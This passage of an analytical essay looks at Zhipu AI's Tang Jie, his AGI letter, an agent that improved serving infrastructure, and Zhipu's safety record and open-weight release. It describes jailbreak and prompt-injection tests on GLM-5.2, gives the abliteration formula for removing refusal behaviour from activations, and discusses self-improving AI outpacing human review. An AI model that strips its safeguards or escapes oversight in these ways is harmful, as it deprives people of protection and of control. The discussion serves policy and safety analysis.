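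Two others on the panel were more cautious. Yao Shunyu of Tencent saw gradual change and thought self-learning had already begun in products such as Claude Code, where the model wrote most of the program's own code. He also asked what level of performance would convince people that a new paradigm had arrived. Tang's forecast did not specify one, so it is hard to judge. Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team expected a real advance in memory to take at least another year.

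Tang was bluntest about the United States. He said Chinese open models had done well, but the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed and outsiders can't see everything the companies have. A month later the GLM-5 team, with Tang as an adviser, wrote that the gap between open models and the best closed ones was narrowing. The SWE-rebench result supports Tang's caution more than the team's claim, but public scores can't settle the matter because he was partly worried about models that nobody outside the companies could test.

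### The July letter

On 11 July 2026 Tang sent Zhipu's staff a letter titled "The great wave has arrived", which 36Kr published in full. In it, he defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence rather than the brilliance of one genius, and says the only test is whether AI can create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity.

Tang's definition is much stricter than Zhang's, under which AI that reaches the average human level across a range of abilities could count as AGI. Zhang liked definitions that can be turned into a list of abilities to work on. Tang's definition doesn't quite fit his own test, since relativity was largely the work of one genius. An AI could pass the test by producing one great theory and still fall far short of everything humanity can do.

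The letter describes three obstacles on the way:

- **Long tasks.** A model should plan and work for weeks, months or even years. Tang's example is a model that searches software for security flaws with an expert's way of thinking and a machine's stamina.
- **Autonomous agent systems.** Groups of agents would work together around the clock. Tang had previously talked of companies with one human employee, but now expected fully automated ones.
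- **Self-evolution.** Models would write code, prepare data and train their successors. This uses more computing power but saves people's time, and Tang considers speed the most important thing.

Zhipu's response is a two-year programme called "Touch High". Its technical parts are a new memory architecture that lets a model learn during a project, a "society" of thousands of specialised agents that debate and check each other's code, and fully automated training. In the automated training, models would generate data by competing with one another and rewrite their own code inside a sandbox. The programme also has a safety component.

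Tang's view of memory and learning had changed since January. He now wrote that memory, continual learning and self-judgement, which people had thought would need a new paradigm, were gradually becoming possible with existing technology. Long inputs and document retrieval come close to memory, frequent new versions come close to continual learning, and the best models show the beginnings of self-judgement.

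The argument is plausible for many practical purposes, since an agent that can reread a million tokens of project notes may not need to remember them. But releasing a new version every few months isn't the same as learning on the job, and in January Tang had complained about the cost of retraining a model for each advance. According to the letter, money is also going into a new memory architecture, so he evidently doesn't think the existing substitutes are enough. His change of mind weakens the January forecast, because if ordinary methods can solve these problems, a new paradigm is less necessary.

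Tang cites a Google DeepMind report to argue that superintelligence will follow AGI. By his account, even if individual models never exceed human level, tenfold annual growth in the number of copies would give 100 million of them after five years, all sharing what they learn. The arithmetic implies a start from 1,000 copies. This argument relies on the ordinary meaning of AGI as human-level AI. By Tang's own definition, AGI would match humanity as a whole, so most people would call it superintelligent from the start.

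Zhang and Tang also place different emphasis on making money. Zhang said that American companies race for the frontier, while Chinese companies turn each stage of progress into something useful, which he compared to laying eggs along the way. In his letter, Tang puts the next level of AI ahead of short-term commercial returns. Both agree that everything Zhipu sells depends on the strength of its base model, so they may disagree more about timing than direction.

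### The smallest loop

On 17 September 2026 Tang published what he considered the first evidence of self-improvement at Zhipu. An agent running on GLM-5.3 had built and tuned the system that serves a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to users. The system ran on more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips. Its throughput (the work it handles in a given time) tripled in under two weeks, according to The Paper's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026). *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (Lü, 2026) gives the figure as 3.2 times and adds that the agent did most of the work.

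The job was difficult because the chips had limited memory and limited connections between them, some basic software was missing, and the documentation was often unclear. The agent usually got stuck because it couldn't tell why a change had made things worse, and seldom because it couldn't write the code. A 20% drop in throughput doesn't show which part is at fault, and a full test takes hours.

Zhipu's engineers therefore gave the agent what Tang calls dense feedback: quick, cheap checks of whether a particular piece of code computes the right answer, where the time goes, and which option is faster under which conditions. iFeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes three results:

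- Answers became less accurate as inputs got longer. The agent traced this to small rounding errors that built up as the system merged parts of a long input. An open-source library has since adopted the fix.
- A data transfer should have run alongside another step but never did, because some code failed to release a lock that lets only one Python thread run at a time. The fix cut the delay from over 30% to under 1%.
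- One routine calculated the same quantity four times. The agent rewrote it to run 1.71 times as fast, using patterns it had picked up from other programs.

These are real engineering problems, and the second required following a chain of calls across two programming languages. The threefold gain is harder to judge, because a first version on unfamiliar chips may have been slow and there is no comparison with a human team given the same two weeks and tools. Zhipu also said the cost per token was comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia chips, which is more informative. The system also handled more than 62 trillion tokens of real traffic in six days.

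A critic could call this engineering automation. People set the goal, built the feedback tools and reviewed every high-risk change, and the agent made a finished model cheaper to run without making any model more intelligent. Tang largely agrees. He wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, though "the smallest loop" already existed, and his team said the system couldn't yet design and train the next model by itself.

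The work could feed into better models in two ways. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts, and the GLM-4.5 team described the speed of this step as a persistent bottleneck, so faster serving could also mean faster training. Each task the agent completes can also become a training exercise for its successors, Lü reports. Zhipu had already tried something similar with GLM-5.3. According to SiliconANGLE, agents built practice environments modelled on real software projects, and a "judge agent" checked that the exercises could be solved. This is closer to models improving models than the September result is, but it is unclear how much of GLM-5.3's progress it explains. A second round of improvements that came faster or went further because of the first would be a stronger demonstration.

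Days before Tang's post, Zhipu completed a financing of about US$5 billion, roughly $2 billion in shares and $3 billion in convertible bonds, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). iFeng gives the total as RMB 33.5 billion, with 60% (about RMB 20 billion, or $3 billion) assigned to recursive self-improvement, meaning models that produce their own data, build their own training environments and improve their own infrastructure. Zhipu says the next generation of GLM will train in environments that the previous one built.

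## What they say about safety and open release, and what Zhipu has done

Safety is the fourth part of Touch High, the plan in Tang's July 2026 letter, and the part he says he most wants to stress. He argues that more capable models need firmer safety constraints. *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) also quotes from the letter, which the South China Morning Post had seen, so the text that 36Kr published is almost certainly genuine.

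Tang's word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. TechNode translated the name of this part of the plan as "extreme safety governance", and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, translated it as "ultimate security governance". Here Tang mostly means keeping a model's behaviour acceptable, but the ambiguity makes his later argument about openness harder to interpret.

### The promises in the letter

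Tang writes that Zhipu builds human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's "value function" as basic axioms, and rejects safety patches added afterward. Building values in means training the model itself to behave well, whereas a patch might be a separate filter that checks each answer before the user sees it.

He doesn't explain how Zhipu does this, and "axiom" promises more than ordinary training can deliver. Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise

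reward = usefulness − λ × harm

where λ sets how heavily harm counts. The model learns a trade-off, and a large enough gain in usefulness can outweigh the penalty. An axiom would rule out the harm however useful the answer was, and no developer has shown how to guarantee that in a large language model. Ethics, social norms and law can also conflict, and Tang doesn't rank them.

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, reviews China's AI rules. Binding rules require security assessments and labels on AI-generated content, among other things. No binding national rule explicitly deals with the dangers of the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A government framework discusses these dangers but isn't binding. Chinese AI regulation therefore gives Zhipu no test for whether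 a model is too dangerous to release.

Tang also promises "resources" on the order of ten billion for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's decisions from the computations inside it. A model can give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and researchers who understood its internals might be able to tell. Tang gives no currency or separate timetable. Ten billion yuan would be about US$1.5 billion, or 14 times the 2025 revenue of $105 million that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports for Zhipu in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu's September financing left only about 13.4 billion yuan for everything except self-improvement. The promise is very large for a company of Zhipu's size, though "resources" could include computing power and staff it already pays for.

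It would also be a big change from Zhipu's existing safety work. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey in spring 2026, Zhipu described a Safety Center with ten or more technical staff, who work on "immediate product safety", including preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and building safety classifiers. A classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs is close to the kind of external patch that Tang says Zhipu has given up. Using both kinds of protection is sensible, but it means the letter overstates the contrast.

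Tang's third promise is that superintelligence and "superalignment" must advance together. Superalignment is the problem of getting AI systems much more capable than people to do what people intend, even when nobody can fully check their work. He mentions a leading foreign model whose developer had delayed its full release because of the risks. He probably means Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working exploits for them.

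The plan is much more specific about capability than about alignment. Tang doesn't say how Zhipu would measure progress on alignment, or whether it would slow down if alignment fell behind, so "together" commits the company to very little.

It is unclear when Tang took up the idea of superalignment. The 2024 AutoGLM paper, which he co-authored with Dong Yuxiao, was more modest, calling for gradual release and for agents that assist people. Zhang Peng's shopping example reflects a similar caution. Neither deals with systems that people can no longer supervise, and Zhang's and Dong's public positions on that problem are also unclear.

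Tang writes that Zhipu has held since its founding that AI must serve both human welfare and national strategy. He treats these as compatible and doesn't say which comes first. US officials have accused Zhipu of supporting the Chinese military, which the company denies.

### Self-improvement and human oversight

On 2 November, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang saw recursive self-improvement as a critical route to AGI. Tang argued that AI able to improve its own development could transform research but also create new risks for human oversight.

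The concern applies to Zhipu's plan. In the July letter, Tang wanted automated training to free AI's progress from the physical limits of human engineers. But those engineers also check the work, as they did with the high-risk changes in Zhipu's September demonstration. If agents proposed ten times as many changes and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each change would get a tenth of the attention. Zhipu could have other models review the changes, but then people would have to trust those models.

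*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which had also warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Neither the article nor Tang's letter called for slowing down. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Tang is at least a partial exception, since he describes a path from AGI to superintelligence and calls for alignment research to match.

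### The argument for open weights

In arguing for openness, Tang writes that frontier AI shouldn't belong to a few people, and that a few rules shouldn't be able to take it away at any moment. He argues that real *anquan* comes from people building, sharing and supervising AI in the open, not from closed technology and barriers. He offers GLM-5.2 as proof of Zhipu's commitment. Zhipu released the model's weights in June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence doesn't exclude any country or purpose.

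Events that summer strengthened the argument about access. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Tang doesn't mention either case, but they show how quickly customers can lose a model that runs only on its developer's servers. A company that has already downloaded GLM-5.2 can't lose access to it this way.

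China might restrict access too. Popa (2026) notes in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Tang's letter came shortly after Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models. Under such limits, Tang would have to choose between his two commitments, because serving national strategy would mean keeping the best models from many of the people he wants to have them.

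Some evidence supports the argument about scrutiny. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't have to rely on Zhipu's service or the company's account of the model. It published a detailed assessment dated three weeks after the release. The assessment was useful because Zhipu had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or ability to carry out cyberattacks.

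The results were mixed:

- **Malicious cyber questions.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly harmful purpose. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- **Building exploits.** CAISI gave the model ten tasks based on real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it never refused.
- **Sensitive biology.** It answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but far more than the American ones.
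- **Hijacking.** An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks that an automated system kept refining, it held out longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones.

CAISI is part of a rival government, but its assessment is more credible because it reported strengths as well as weaknesses. The comparison with American models is slightly uneven because CAISI tested those models with their companies' external filters on, whereas a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 has only the safeguards built into its weights. Zhipu's own service may therefore be safer than these results suggest, but the results are a fair guide to how safe a downloaded copy is.

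### Safeguards that users can remove

Open release makes Tang's preference for built-in values more reasonable, because external filters stay on the developer's servers and only the values inside the model are released with it. But users can remove those values too. CAISI points out that anyone running an open model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

One method is called abliteration. Researchers compare a model's internal activity when it refuses requests with its activity when it answers them. The difference often lies mostly along one direction in the space of numbers the model computes with. If *h* is the list of numbers at some point in the network and *r* is that direction, scaled to length one, they replace *h* with

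*h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

which removes the part of the signal that leads to a refusal and leaves the rest alone. This is much cheaper than training a model. It also came out of interpretability research, the field Tang wants to fund, so a better understanding of a model's internals can help people remove safeguards as well as strengthen them.

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this. It also reported emergency drills, a 24-hour duty roster and contacts in government. These measures protect Zhipu's customers, but not people who run downloaded copies of the weights independently, because Zhipu can't recall those copies.

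The best time to test an open model for danger is before release, ideally by imitating a determined attacker. A developer can fine-tune its own model on dangerous tasks and measure how capable it becomes, as OpenAI did for biology and cyberattacks with its open model gpt-oss. Zhipu's survey answers indicate that it tested its flagship model this way only for deception and autonomy, not for biological, chemical or cyber risks. It also commissioned no independent organisation to test that model for dangerous capabilities before release. The survey predates GLM-5.2, which may have been tested more thoroughly.

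It is unclear whether Zhipu has ever replied directly to the objection about recall. It could argue that its models have so far trailed the most dangerous ones. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on CAISI's full set of browser exploits, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Those three had their external filters off. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities about level with those of a closed model released four months earlier, so releasing GLM-5.2 probably added only modestly to what skilled attackers could already do.

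That defence gets weaker as Zhipu catches up, and catching up is the purpose of Touch High. Tang cites a foreign company's decision to hold back a powerful model as a reason for urgency, yet he promises to make the most advanced AI as open as possible. He does not set a level of capability at which Zhipu would withhold a model's weights.

### Commitments, disclosures and grades

Setting such levels is one of the main purposes of a safety framework, which Zhipu has promised to publish. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. More than a year after that deadline, Zhipu confirmed in the survey that it had not yet done so. It has also signed Chinese industry commitments, including ones on incident response and openness about safety measures.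 One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such pledges as "generic".

Zhipu has some private safety arrangements. It told the institute that it released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations. The institute found no details of those evaluations in the GLM-5 technical report, only a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds flaws in real software. Zhipu presented the score as a measure of ability, not as part of a risk assessment. The company also indicated that it has a written policy of telling regulators when a model exceeds its limit for acceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no such policy. But outsiders can't judge how strict Zhipu's limit is.

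Zhipu also says it has an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. It hasn't published the plan because the field is changing quickly and the solutions are still uncertain. That is understandable, but it fits badly with Tang's view that safety comes from supervision in the open. Outside criticism would be especially useful while the solutions are uncertain.

The institute's reviewers gave Zhipu a D− in July 2026, down from a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025):

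| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C− | D |
| **Overall (out of 4.3)** | **D (1.12)** | **D− (0.88)** |

Zhipu came fifth of nine companies in July, ahead of the other two Chinese developers, though it beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 points. The institute credited it with being more open than its Chinese peers and with doing some safety research as part of its products. The main criticisms were the missing framework, the lack of a clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel, and a reliance on government guidance that amounted to "complete passivity" about extreme risks.

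The grades reflect disclosure as much as safety, because reviewers worked from public documents and companies' own answers and could give little credit for work that Zhipu keeps private. Some reviewers found little to evaluate on governance, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute acknowledges that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with regulators in other ways. The fall since December is hard to interpret because the institute added two indicators on current harms and a new reviewer.

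Six of the nine companies, including Zhipu, got an F for existential safety. The best grade was a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. Reviewers criticised both for racing towards recursive self-improvement, which is also Zhipu's aim. But the two American companies have published frameworks and much more safety research than Zhipu, so outsiders have something to hold them to. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and Tang wrote his letter.
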